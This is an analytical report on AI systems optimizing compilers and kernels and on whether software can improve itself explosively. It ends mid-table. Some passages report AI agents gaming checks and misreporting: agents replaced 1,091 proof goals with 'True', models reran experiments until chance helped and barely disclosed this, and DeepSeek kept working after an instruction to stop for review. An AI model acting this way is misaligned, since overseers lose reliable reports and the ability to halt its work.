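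### Superoptimizers and learned heuristics

A superoptimizer searches for the fastest version of a short piece of code instead of applying a fixed set of rules. The name comes from a 1987 program by Massalin, which went through short sequences of machine instructions and tested whether each gave the right answers. Passing tests doesn't prove a sequence is correct, so Lopes and Regehr class the program as unsound. Two later tools, STOKE and Souper, accept only replacements they can show to be correct. STOKE makes random changes to x86 code, while Souper constructs replacements for pieces of LLVM's intermediate representation.

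Lopes and Regehr wanted to turn such discoveries into general rules that a compiler could apply quickly to any program. For example, a program might extract the lowest bit of a 32-bit number and flip it by shifting the number left 31 places, shifting it back and adding 1. A rule can replace these three operations with two, flipping all the bits and then keeping only the lowest.

The number of possible instruction sequences grows so quickly with length that superoptimizers have mostly worked on tiny pieces of code without loops. *SuperCoder* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports that problems in earlier test collections had at most 15 lines of assembly, the readable form of machine code.

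Machine learning has been used more to choose when to apply the optimizations a compiler already has. LLVM normally uses a hand-written heuristic to decide whether to inline a function call. MLGO, a framework Google introduced in 2021, can replace that heuristic with a trained neural network. A bad inlining decision can make the program slower or larger, but not incorrect.

In *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) tested one of these networks on more than ten of Google's production programs and found that it made them 8.5% smaller on average. Smaller programs are useful on phones and other devices with little storage, but this figure does not measure speed.

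### Gains on single kernels

Much of the recent AI work speeds up kernels, the small routines that do a program's heaviest calculations. In 2023, Google DeepMind's AlphaDev learned by trial and error to build sorting routines one machine instruction at a time. DeepMind reported that the routines were up to 70% faster on very short lists but only about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000 items.

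DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses language models to rewrite code in any programming language. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A programmer supplies instructions, a first version of the code and a program that scores each new version. AlphaEvolve picks an existing version from its database and has a language model modify it. It then compiles and scores the result, adds the best correct versions to the database and repeats. It also keeps some versions that differ from the highest-scoring ones, to avoid getting stuck on one approach.

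Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up a matrix multiplication kernel in Gemini, Google's language model, by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A 23% speedup reduces the kernel's running time by about 19%, so by Amdahl's law the kernel must have taken about 5% of the training time. Compilers improving at Proebsting's 4% a year would take about three months to produce the same saving. AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, another important kernel, by up to 32.5%.

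Some later gains are far larger. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Under Proebsting's law, compiler improvements would take 18 years to double a program's speed. But Klarna's gain applies only to its own program, whereas a better compiler can speed up many programs.

*CAKE* (2026) describes how developers improved a GPU compiler and a coding agent together, so that the compiler could gain features the agent needed. The agent wrote a version of Kimi Delta Attention, a routine for a new type of language model, without seeing the official code. On Nvidia's B200 chip, the agent's version ran an average of 2.05 times as fast as the official one across six input sizes. In another test, the agent cut the running time of an existing matrix kernel by 18% to 23% across 35 input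 sizes.

These are large gains over working code, but if a kernel takes 5% of a program's running time, making it 2.05 times as fast cuts that time by only 2.6%.

### A new inliner for LLVM

Magellan applies AlphaEvolve to the compiler itself. Other systems, such as *AutoPass* (2026), have language models tune LLVM's passes for individual programs, which means a new search for each one. Magellan instead rewrites the heuristic that decides which calls LLVM inlines, so a single search can benefit every program that LLVM compiles afterwards. Each round has four steps:

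1. A language model writes C++ code for the heuristic and leaves its numerical thresholds adjustable.
2. The system rebuilds LLVM with the new code, compiles a large program and measures the program's size or speed.
3. A separate tuning tool tries other values for the thresholds.
4. AlphaEvolve uses the results to choose which versions the language model should modify next.

LLVM checks separately whether it is allowed to inline each call, so none of the heuristics can make a compiled program incorrect.

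Chen and colleagues first used Magellan to shrink one of Google's search programs. Magellan started from a rule that never inlined anything and, in a day and a half, found a heuristic that made the program 5.2% smaller than LLVM's own heuristic did. Much of the saving came from inlining functions with only one caller, since the compiler can then delete the original copy. The new code was 143 lines long, compared with 2,115 for the code it replaced, although LLVM's version also has to consider speed.

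Improving speed was much harder. The researchers tested on Clang, compiled at -O3 with both profile-guided and link-time optimization, a stronger baseline than most AI systems are tested against. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search stalled at a heuristic that made Clang 2.4% slower than LLVM's own heuristic did. A fresh search with the newer Gemini 3 Pro had not beaten LLVM's heuristic after about a week. The researchers then had Gemini 3 Pro continue from Gemini 2.5 Pro's best version, and this search found a heuristic that made Clang 0.61% faster than LLVM's did.

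A gain of 0.61% equals about eight weeks of compiler progress at 4% a year, or about four months at the 1.8% a year measured between Clang 8 and Clang 20. But the researchers measured the speedup only on Clang, the program they had used for the search. A lucky memory layout could also explain a gain this small, especially since the tuning tool tried 40 sets of thresholds in every round.

In another test, Magellan searched for a better order in which to assign values to registers. The best version it found gave every value the same priority and came within 0.15% of LLVM's elaborate hand-written heuristic. The search didn't make the test program any faster, but it suggests that the heuristic's complexity was adding very little, at least for that program.

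### Language models that rewrite assembly

Wei and colleagues gave language models a C program and the assembly that GCC had produced from it at -O3, and asked for faster assembly. The 200 test programs came from programming contests and averaged 22 lines of C.

Claude Opus 4, the best of the 23 existing models the researchers tried, wrote assembly that passed all the tests for about half of the programs. They then trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, by reinforcement learning. Its reward was zero if the new program failed any test, and otherwise equal to the speedup. Training raised the share of programs that passed from 61% to 95%, and the average speedup from 1.10x to 1.46x. Taking the fastest correct version from eight attempts raised the average speedup to 1.93x.

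For comparison, -O3 made the same programs 2.65 times as fast as -O0. A further 1.46-fold speedup would take almost ten years at Proebsting's rate, but there are several reasons not to count it as ten years of compiler progress.

The researchers couldn't prove that the new assembly was correct, and relied on about nine tests per program. The tests ran 96% of the lines of code, but a compiler has to be right for every valid input. The average counts a failed or slower attempt as a speedup of 1, because the user could go back to GCC's version. This is reasonable in practice, but it biases the average upward, because random timing errors can raise a program's measured speedup but can't lower it below 1.

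Some of the changes weren't optimizations in the usual sense. The researchers found that about a quarter of Claude Opus 4's best versions had removed a security check that detects damage to the stack. A programmer can turn that check off with a compiler setting. About a quarter had simplified the algorithm or replaced custom code with standard library routines, which a compiler can seldom do.

In one example, the model replaced a loop with a single instruction that counts the 1s in a binary number. The basic 64-bit x86 instruction set doesn't include that instruction, so GCC can use it only if the programmer specifies a processor that has it. Part of the gain in cases like this comes from comparing code for newer processors with code that also has to run on older ones.

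These systems also depended on the compiler they were meant to outperform. When the researchers gave their trained model only the C source, without GCC's assembly, none of its output compiled.

### Anthropic's C compiler

Agents can now write a whole compiler. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel to write a C compiler. They produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working version of the Linux operating system for three types of processor, with some help from GCC on x86.

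GCC also helped the agents find bugs. While working on Linux, all 16 kept hitting the same error and overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini therefore had GCC compile most of the files, chosen at random, and had the new compiler compile the rest. If Linux then failed to run, the fault had to be in the files the new compiler had compiled, so each agent could look for bugs in a different set of files.

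One agent's job was to make the compiled programs fast, but it had little success. Carlini wrote that even with every optimization on, the new compiler produced less efficient code than GCC did with optimization off. He tried hard to fix this and other problems, but new features and fixes kept breaking parts that already worked.

Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, an April Fools' article with real measurements, independently compared the new compiler with GCC on the eight SPEC CPU 2017 programs written entirely in C. The programs lost more than 70% of their performance on average, which means they took over three times as long to run. Scott measured roughly the same gap between unoptimized and optimized integer programs. The vehicle-scheduling program, mcf, had the smallest loss, at less than 35%. Some programs executed more than ten times as many instructions as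 they did when compiled with GCC.

Gnanasekaran, in *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, tested a program that simulates a simple theoretical computer. When compiled with the Claude C Compiler, the program ran 2.8 times slower than with GCC at -O2 but 12% faster than with GCC at -O0, so Carlini's description doesn't hold for every program.

*CCC vs GCC* (2026), a blog post on harshanu.space, reports a much worse result for the database engine SQLite. GCC's unoptimized build finished 42 database operations in 10.3 seconds, while the new compiler's build took over two hours, or 737 times as long. One query accounted for nearly all of that time, taking 7,432 seconds instead of 0.047. The other operations together took roughly 15 times as long.

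The slow version of the query was probably doing far more work than GCC's version, perhaps because of a compiler bug that left the answer unchanged. According to the post, the query was slow because a small delay was repeated in a billion steps of a loop, but GCC's version could not have carried out a billion steps in 0.047 seconds. The figure of 737 is therefore a poor measure of how fast the compiler's code usually runs.

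A smaller but more informative test in the same post used a function with 32 local variables, more than the processor's registers can hold at once. The new compiler's version took 8.6 seconds, compared with 2.0 for GCC at -O0 and 0.2 at -O2. Its code kept almost every variable in memory and moved values through a single register. Good register allocation was one of the most valuable parts of Chow's optimizer in 1983, and the new compiler largely lacked it. In the post's tests, the new compiler's optimization levels also made no difference to its output.

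In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison quotes Chris Lattner, who started LLVM and reviewed the code, comparing it to "a competent textbook implementation". The experiment made writing a compiler much cheaper, but it didn't make compiled programs faster than GCC already could.

### CompCert4Lean

By the autumn of 2026, agents could add optimizations to an existing compiler and prove them correct. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked with CompCert, a C compiler with a mathematical proof that its assembly output behaves as the source program requires. CompCert's developers wrote the proof in the proof assistant Rocq, a program that checks every step of a proof. The first version took about three person-years.

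#### Moving the compiler to Lean

The researchers wanted a version of CompCert in Lean, a newer proof assistant that AI systems have used for many recent results in mathematics. One of them directed a team of agents that translated the compiler and its proofs in about six weeks. The translation contains 392,000 lines of Lean and completes all 4,908 proofs on the project's list.

The human mostly assigned and scheduled work. The researchers classified only three of the 1,071 messages to the agents as giving technical direction. But the project still needed careful checking. The first review found that agents had replaced 1,091 of the statements to be proved with "True", which is trivial to prove, and that the compiler had still built without errors.

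The translated compiler behaved almost exactly like the original, but it compiled programs about half as fast. On 29 small test programs, the code it generated took only 0.4% longer to run than the original's.

#### A day of optimization

Wang and colleagues then tested whether an agent could make the compiled programs run faster. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6-astra 24 hours of active working time with the Lean version and, separately, 24 hours with the original Rocq version. The agent chose an optimization, wrote it, extended the correctness proof to cover it and timed the results. It had to keep the proof intact and stay within limits on compile time. They repeated the experiment with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1.

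The table shows how much less time programs took to run when compiled with each model's final compiler than with the original CompCert 3.17. The SPEC column covers ten inputs to six programs from the 2026 suite.

| Model | Version | 29 small programs | Ten SPEC inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | Lean | 11.7% | 6.9% |
| GPT-6-astra | Rocq | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | Lean | 5.0% | 8.9% |
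| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | Rocq | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 | Lean | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 | Rocq | 0.6% | 1.9% |

A program that takes 11.7% less time has a speedup ratio of 1/0.883, or 1.13. Compilers would need about three years to match that at Proebsting's rate of 4% a year, or seven years at Clang's recent 1.8%. The 6.9% gain on the SPEC inputs equals a little under two years of improvement at Proebsting's rate.

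GPT-6-astra added three passes to the Lean version. Loop unrolling copies the body of a loop so that the compiler can optimize several steps together. Path splitting makes separate copies of the code that follows a branch so that the compiler can use what it knows about each path. Instruction scheduling swaps neighboring instructions that don't depend on each other. The agent also widened the rules for inlining and changed how the compiler decides which values to keep in registers.

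Each new pass needed a proof that it preserves a program's behavior. For unrolling and path splitting, the agent proved that the compiler can copy code and redirect the program among the copies without changing the result. This proof covers both passes because it holds whichever copies the compiler makes. Scheduling was harder because the states of the old and new programs briefly differ when each has executed an instruction that the other hasn't reached. The agent proved that the states match again once both programs have executed both instructions.

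In the Rocq version, the same agent added no new passes and made only small changes to existing ones. It also produced fewer versions that passed a full build and proof check, 40 compared with 106 in Lean. DeepSeek and Kimi added no new passes in either version. They got their gains by adjusting existing compiler rules, mainly those for inlining.

#### The starting point and the noise

Part of the 11.7% came from changes made before the agent began. Across all 39 tests, the Lean compiler that GPT-6-astra started from already produced programs that took 1.8% less time than the original CompCert's. The final compiler's programs took 10.5% less time than the original's. The agent therefore cut running time by about 8.9%, or 2.4 years of progress at Proebsting's rate. The same calculation gives 2.9% for DeepSeek and 2.5% for Kimi. In Rocq, where the starting compiler was the original CompCert,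 the three models gained 2.3%, 1.2% and 1.0%.

The measurements are also noisy. All three models started from the same Lean compiler, but the programs it compiled took 1.8% less time than the original compiler's in the GPT-6-astra measurements, 3.2% less in the DeepSeek measurements and 0.4% more in the Kimi measurements. This spread of over three percentage points for identical code is larger than any of the gains in Rocq.

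Some of Lean's advantage may come from the choice of inputs. For GPT-6-astra and DeepSeek, the researchers tested the Lean and Rocq versions with different inputs to a few of the small programs. They used the same inputs for both versions only with Kimi, where Lean's advantage was smallest. On the SPEC inputs, Kimi's Rocq version was slightly ahead.

Each model attempted each version only once, so luck could explain part of the difference between Lean and Rocq. DeepSeek's attempts may not have been independent, because it found records of earlier optimization work and continued despite an instruction to stop for review. The comparison is good evidence that GPT-6-astra did better in Lean on this occasion, but it can't show whether Lean was the reason.

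It is also unclear how much other programs would gain, because the agents tuned the compiler on the same programs that the researchers used to report the results. Wang and colleagues inspected the GPT-6-astra and DeepSeek versions and found no code that recognized a particular benchmark, but some of the rules were narrow. One rule unrolls loops that contain a division, but only if they meet several limits on size and structure. The researchers didn't test whether such rules help unfamiliar programs.

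#### Catching up with GCC

CompCert produces slower code than GCC, partly because every new optimization needs a proof. The table gives compiled programs' running times as a fraction of their running times with the original CompCert, so lower is faster. The middle columns are for GPT-6-astra's final compilers.

| Programs | Rocq version | Lean version | GCC 15.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 small programs | 0.977 | 0.883 | 0.796 |
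| LBM (fluid simulation) | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.651 |
| Neutron (particle transport) | 1.002 | 0.964 | 0.457 |
| TeaLeaf (heat conduction) | 0.978 | 0.893 | 0.629 |
| NAB (molecular modeling) | 0.982 | 0.898 | 0.656 |
| Zstd (compression) | 0.897 | 0.831 | 0.722 |
| SQLite (database) | 0.925 | 0.905 | 0.990 |

On the small programs, the agent closed a little over half of the gap in running time between CompCert and GCC, measured on a log scale, and GCC's code still took 10% less time. On the SPEC inputs, the agent closed only about 14% of the gap, and GCC's code still took 36% less time.

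SQLite is an exception, running about 9% faster when compiled with the agent's version of CompCert than with GCC. GCC had almost no advantage over the original CompCert on that program. The GCC figure comes from a single run on a different day, so the comparison needs to be repeated before concluding that the agent's version is faster.

Most of the optimizations were old. Allen and Cocke's 1971 catalogue already included loop unrolling, inlining and instruction scheduling. The agent's last improvement was to give loops more weight when deciding which values to keep in registers, and the 1957 Fortran compiler also gave priority to the busiest loops.

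The gains shrank as the agent worked through these ideas. It kept nine sets of changes. The first three produced about two thirds of the total improvement, and the other six together cut running time by 2.9%. Unrolling loops into four copies gave the largest single gain, a 3.7% cut in running time.

These gains help people who need a compiler proven correct, because they can't just switch to GCC. The experiment also suggests that agents can take over much of the labor that kept known optimizations out of CompCert. But a compiler that is behind can improve quickly by adopting techniques others have worked out, as JavaScript engines did in 2008. CompCert's improvement on the small programs can fairly be described as three years of progress in a day, but GCC and LLVM can't repeat it by adding optimizations they already have.

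### Progress at the frontier

Arranging the results by what the researchers had to beat gives a better idea of how automation affects the best compilers.

| Result | Starting point | Speedup ratio | Time needed at 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magellan's inliner, tested on Clang | LLVM at -O3 with profiles and link-time optimization | 1.006 | 2 months |
| AlphaEvolve's kernel, tested on Gemini training | Google's existing code | 1.01 | 3 months |
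| GPT-6-astra's own gain in CompCert4Lean, 39 tests | A verified compiler slower than GCC | 1.10 | 2.4 years |
| SuperCoder, 200 contest programs | GCC at -O3 | 1.46 | 10 years |

The large gains were made on a slower compiler or on tiny programs whose new code has only passed tests. Gains on large programs that experts had already optimized are about 1% or less. Only the CompCert4Lean and Magellan results are improvements to a compiler, and only Magellan's improved one of the fastest compilers.

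Small gains could still raise the rate of improvement if they came often enough, and a week of searching is a short time for compiler development. If Magellan could make programs 0.61% faster every month, they would get 7.6% faster a year and double in speed in about nine and a half years, roughly twice as fast as Proebsting's law. But the search had to go through two language models to produce one such gain, and Chen and colleagues don't report a second gain on top of it.

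## What the record implies for software that improves software

A compiler is software that improves other software, so its history might suggest how quickly AI systems could improve programs, including themselves. The pessimistic argument runs like this:

1. An optimizing compiler makes programs faster, and it can compile itself.
2. Decades of work on compilers have made programs only a few percent faster each year.
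3. Other software that improves software will run into similar limits.
4. Automating the improvement of software will therefore bring low returns.

The measurements support the first two statements. The third is an assumption, and the conclusion depends on it.

### Compilers that compile themselves

If developers run an optimizing compiler on its own source code, the new copy runs faster but applies the same optimizations as the old one. Using the new copy to compile the source again produces an identical program, so the speedup happens only once.

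*Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares having a compiler compile itself to buying a single bond, because the compiler has nothing to reinvest after the first round. By contrast, an investor with $100,000 in bonds at 5% interest who reinvests 80% of the payments will see the total grow by 4% a year and double in about 18 years.

Yudkowsky believed that AI could improve itself explosively, and used compilers as an example of software that lacks what such a process would need. In the comments on the post, he told the economist Robin Hanson that most AIs wouldn't improve explosively either, because a process applied to itself can stall "for a billion years if its current output is flat or bounded." A commenter pointed out in reply that this left open which kinds of AI would do better.

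A compiler that searches for optimizations until it runs out of time is a harder case, because a faster copy can search further. But the search for better GCC options described earlier suggests that this would add little. Going from 50 trials to 500 raised the average gain by 3.6 percentage points. If the gain grows with the logarithm of the number of trials, a compiler that becomes 2% faster can run 2% more trials in the same time, which adds another 0.03 points. The next round adds less than a thousandth of a point.

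Yudkowsky made a broader claim in his December 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*. According to a summary of the post, a process that is good at developing other processes should either level off or improve explosively when applied to itself, and is very unlikely to improve at a human pace. The outcome depends on how much further improvement a system gets by putting its gains back into research, which Yudkowsky later called returns on cognitive reinvestment in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

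### A model of returns to research

A simple model makes the disagreement easier to follow. Let A be the level of the software, such as how fast compiled programs run, and let E be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

annual growth of A = c × E^λ / A^β

The constant c sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace of improvement. The exponent is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for the same computers. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvement becomes as the software gets better and researchers use up the easy ideas.

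The returns parameter is the ratio of the two:

r = λ / β

If people do the research and their effort grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at r times that rate, so each doubling of effort then brings r doublings of A.

But if the software does the research, improving it also increases the research effort. Suppose that doubling A also doubles E. The table shows what happens when λ is 1 and the first doubling of A takes a year.

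| r | Pace of improvement after A doubles | Length of the first four doublings, in years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Half as fast | 1, 2, 4, 8 |
| 1 | Unchanged | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 41% faster | 1, 0.71, 0.50, 0.35 |

Growth accelerates only if r is above 1. If r is 2, doubling times shrink so quickly that the model predicts infinitely many doublings within about 3.4 years. No real process can do that, so something the model leaves out, such as a shortage of hardware, would have to stop the acceleration.

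Yudkowsky's two outcomes correspond to values of r below and above 1, since steady growth requires r to be exactly 1. Values near 1 are hard to tell apart at first. If the first doubling takes a year, the fourth takes 1.7 years when r is 0.8 and 0.7 years when r is 1.2. Compilers recently took about 39 years to double the speed of programs, so comparing their first and fourth doublings would take more than a century.

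The feedback may also be partial. If improving A by 1% raises research effort by *f* percent, growth accelerates only if r × *f* is above 1. The value of *f* is 1 for software that does all the research itself, and far lower for a tool researchers use occasionally.

### Estimating r for compilers

Release comparisons roughly measure how fast A has grown for compilers. Estimating r also requires knowing how fast research effort has grown, and nobody seems to have tracked that. Regehr's guess of a few thousand people is for a single point in time, so it can't be used to calculate growth.

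The table shows the values of r that different growth rates of effort would imply.

| Annual growth in research effort | r if programs speed up by 1.8% a year (Clang 8 to 20) | r at Proebsting's 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| 2% | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A slow rate of improvement therefore doesn't imply a low r. If the number of compiler researchers has barely grown for decades, a gain of 1.8% a year would imply a very high r. If the field grew from ten full-time researchers in 1955 to 3,000 in 2015, effort rose by 10% a year, and r is well below 1.

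The field's long growth, from a few small teams to thousands of people, makes the lower values of r more likely. But much of that growth went into supporting new languages and processors rather than making programs faster, so counting everyone who works on compilers would exaggerate the growth in relevant effort and make r look too low.

The model also holds r constant, so the software can always double again. But a program that must produce the same output on the same machine has a fastest possible version, though it may be far off. As compilers approach that limit, r has to fall toward zero.

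### How much a faster compiler speeds up research

Compiler developers use compilers, so a faster one saves them some time. The likely reading of the test on LLVM Discourse that used Clang itself as the program is that six years of progress made the compiler about 2% faster.

Suppose developers spend 5% of their working time waiting for a compiler. Amdahl's law shows how the answer depends on this assumed share.

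| Share of research time spent compiling | Research speedup from a compiler that runs 2% faster | Research speedup if compiling took no time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02% | 1% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 20% | 0.4% | 25% |
| 50% | 1% | 100% |

If 5% of research time depends on compiler speed, one year's gain of 1.80% makes research about 0.1% faster. LLVM has a major release about every six months, so the next one would arrive roughly four hours early. After 39 years, compilers would have doubled their own speed, but the time saved would raise the annual gain only from 1.80% to 1.85%.

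In the growth model, a share of 5% corresponds to an *f* of about 0.05, so *r* would have to be above 20 for progress to accelerate. All plausible estimates of *r* are far lower. This explains why compiler progress hasn't accelerated, whatever the returns to compiler research may be.

The feedback may have been negative. LLVM 11 took 2.2 times as long as LLVM 2.7 to build the same library, because newer releases do more optimizing. If the developers' own builds slowed by the same factor, builds that had taken up 5% of their time would have grown to the equivalent of 11%, slowing research by nearly 6% on the same hardware, though faster computers have presumably made up for it.

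This calculation counts only the time that compilers take to run. A commenter on another of Yudkowsky's posts, *Recursion, Magic*, asked whether an office worker with modern computer tools was really only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even at creating better computer tools. The question is fair, because compilers let people write compilers in C++ instead of machine code, which saves far more work than shortening each build by a few seconds.

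But if that broader kind of help were enough to produce runaway growth, compiler progress should have sped up as tools improved. Smaragdakis's figures imply that programmers' productivity grows by about 12.6% a year. If compiler developers' productivity grew at that rate, their effective effort would have too, even with no new hires. A gain of 1.8% a year would then imply an r of only 0.15, and a gain of 4% would imply an r of 0.33. These values are as rough as his figures, but they are some evidence that the returns to compiler research really are low.

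### Progress in other kinds of software

Chess programs have a record almost as long as that of compilers. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collects results for programs from 1957 to 2019. The programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates chess players by their results against one another, while the computing power they used grew by 38% a year.

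Chess programs gained 242 rating points with a tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, growth in computing power accounts for about 34 of the 37.6 points gained each year, which leaves 3.7 for better programs. Computing power would have to grow by about 3.6% a year to add the same 3.7 points. Improvements to the programs therefore had the same effect as doubling computing power every 20 years, which is close to Proebsting's rate.

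This figure depends heavily on how many rating points faster hardware is assumed to add. The developers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, expected a gain of 200 points for every tenfold increase in speed. On that assumption, better programs account for 9.6 points a year, equivalent to a 12% annual increase in speed, which compounds to a doubling in about six years.

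Programs and computers improved at the same time, so a statistical comparison can easily credit hardware with gains that came from software. Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in chess ratings to computing power and 12% to everything else. But they cite a study which found that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a single ordinary PC from 1994. Deep Blue needed 480 specialized processors. The study's result is hard to reconcile with chess programs improving by only a few percent a year.

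AI training methods have improved much faster than compilers. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, studied pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. They took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two, and tested the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better recipes cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 3.7, and better data by a factor of 12.

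The table lists these results alongside those for compilers and chess. In its last four rows, a doubling means that the computing power needed for the same result halved.

| Software | Period | Annual rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clang, speed of compiled programs | 2019–2025 | 1.8% | 39 years |
| Chess programs, 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power | 1957–2019 | 3.6% | 20 years |
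| Chess programs, 200 points per tenfold increase | 1957–2019 | 12% | 6 years |
| Language models, better recipes | 2019–2025 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| Language models, better data | 2019–2025 | 51% | 1.7 years |

Compilers are at the slow end of this range. The figures for language models come from small training runs of at most 10^19 arithmetic operations, and they include only published recipes and public data, so progress inside AI companies may have been different.

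#### The drop in pretraining loss

The newest evidence on training comes from OpenAI, which published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models in November 2026. This number, also called pretraining loss, measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, then analyzed the trend. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

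At those rates, the loss fell more in the nine months after February 2026 (about 0.12) than in the previous four years (about 0.09). But these figures can't be converted into a doubling time for software, because OpenAI also changed how much computing power it used, and a given drop in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed change in speed or cost.

The sudden change may also reflect earlier progress that was delayed. The forum user gw (2026) noted in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years before the jump. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described the model released around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the slow and fast periods should be averaged together, which gives about 0.043 a year, or twice the old rate instead of seven times.

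Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The company's models improved enormously in that time, mostly through later stages of training. Kaplan published a similar curve of falling loss for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and likewise noted that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's figures are thus good evidence that pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but a poor measure of how quickly AI as a whole has improved.

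### How far AI research resembles compiler research

AI researchers have much more freedom than compiler writers. A compiler has to preserve what a program does, but AI researchers can change a model's structure, its training data or the task it trains on. Patel and Han found that better data brought a larger gain than better recipes, and a compiler can't make that kind of change.

Freedom to change the method doesn't guarantee fast progress, though. Chess programmers could change anything, but by the estimates above their programs improved by perhaps 4% to 12% a year beyond the gains from hardware. Thompson and colleagues also studied Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and attributed 49% to 94% of the improvement in all five fields to computing power. In weather prediction, ten times as much computing power made three-day forecasts more accurate by only a third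 of a degree.

Effort may also have grown faster in AI than in compilers. AI companies have been putting rapidly growing amounts of labor and computing power into research, which helps explain why AI has improved faster. But this is also a reason for caution about r, because a field can progress quickly when effort is growing quickly, even if each doubling of effort less than doubles performance.

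If the effort behind language models' training methods grew by 50% a year from 2019 to 2025, better recipes alone would give an r of about 0.5, in the same range as the guesses for compilers. Including better data would raise r to about 1.6, if the two gains multiply. Whether AI research is above the threshold could therefore depend on how fast effort actually grew and whether researchers can keep finding better data.

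The most important difference is that people invented nearly all the optimizations that compilers apply, so the compiler record mostly measures how fast human researchers improved one kind of software. AI agents have only recently begun to write optimizations themselves, and their gains on the fastest compilers have been about 1% or less. AI systems that attempt this kind of research are better evidence of whether software can do it.

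### AI systems that do AI research

Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could invent a training method in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Their research group, Epoch AI, picked a recent technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 had seen the paper on this technique. The group gave each model 3,000 GPU-hours and asked for a new method that would beat a strong existing one.

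Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. Adjusted for that slowdown, the figure was 15%, and the improvement seemed to come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups barely mentioned this, if at all. Compiler testers face the same problem when they pick the fastest of many builds.

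Two newer models had probably seen the paper in training but still fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the method from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several failed experiments. Implementing a known idea was therefore also difficult. However, this was a single task, and Owen and Bye noted that recent models score far better than those from a year earlier.

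AI does better when it has working code to improve and a clear score to aim for. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. Two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, got most of their gains by cutting training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9.0 and 9.75. If each pass takes the same time, that speeds up training by 8% to 17%, about as much as searching through GCC's options speeds up programs. Fable set a new record with deeper changes, including changes to how the program ran on the graphics processor.

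These tests give AI systems whole projects, but in companies people still direct much of the research and AI speeds up parts of it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the number of experiments per active researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August. The company said the increase coincided with greater use of its coding agent and with more computing power, so it can't be credited to the agent alone. OpenAI also warned that hard-to-automate tasks could slow progress as they take up a larger share of researchers' work.

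#### The speedup at Anthropic

The strongest claim that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's performance data, staffing and computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

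The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the benchmark analysis, and it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasons for giving AI most of the credit.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubled pace would mean for researchers. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The calculation has two steps:

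- Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more computing power. If AI speeds up only the work on methods, that work has to go about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
- Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays the same, the speedup in labor has to be the square of the speedup in methods.

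Applying the same steps to METR's other estimates gives the following range.

| Overall speedup | Speedup in finding better methods | Speedup in researchers' labor |
|---|---|---|
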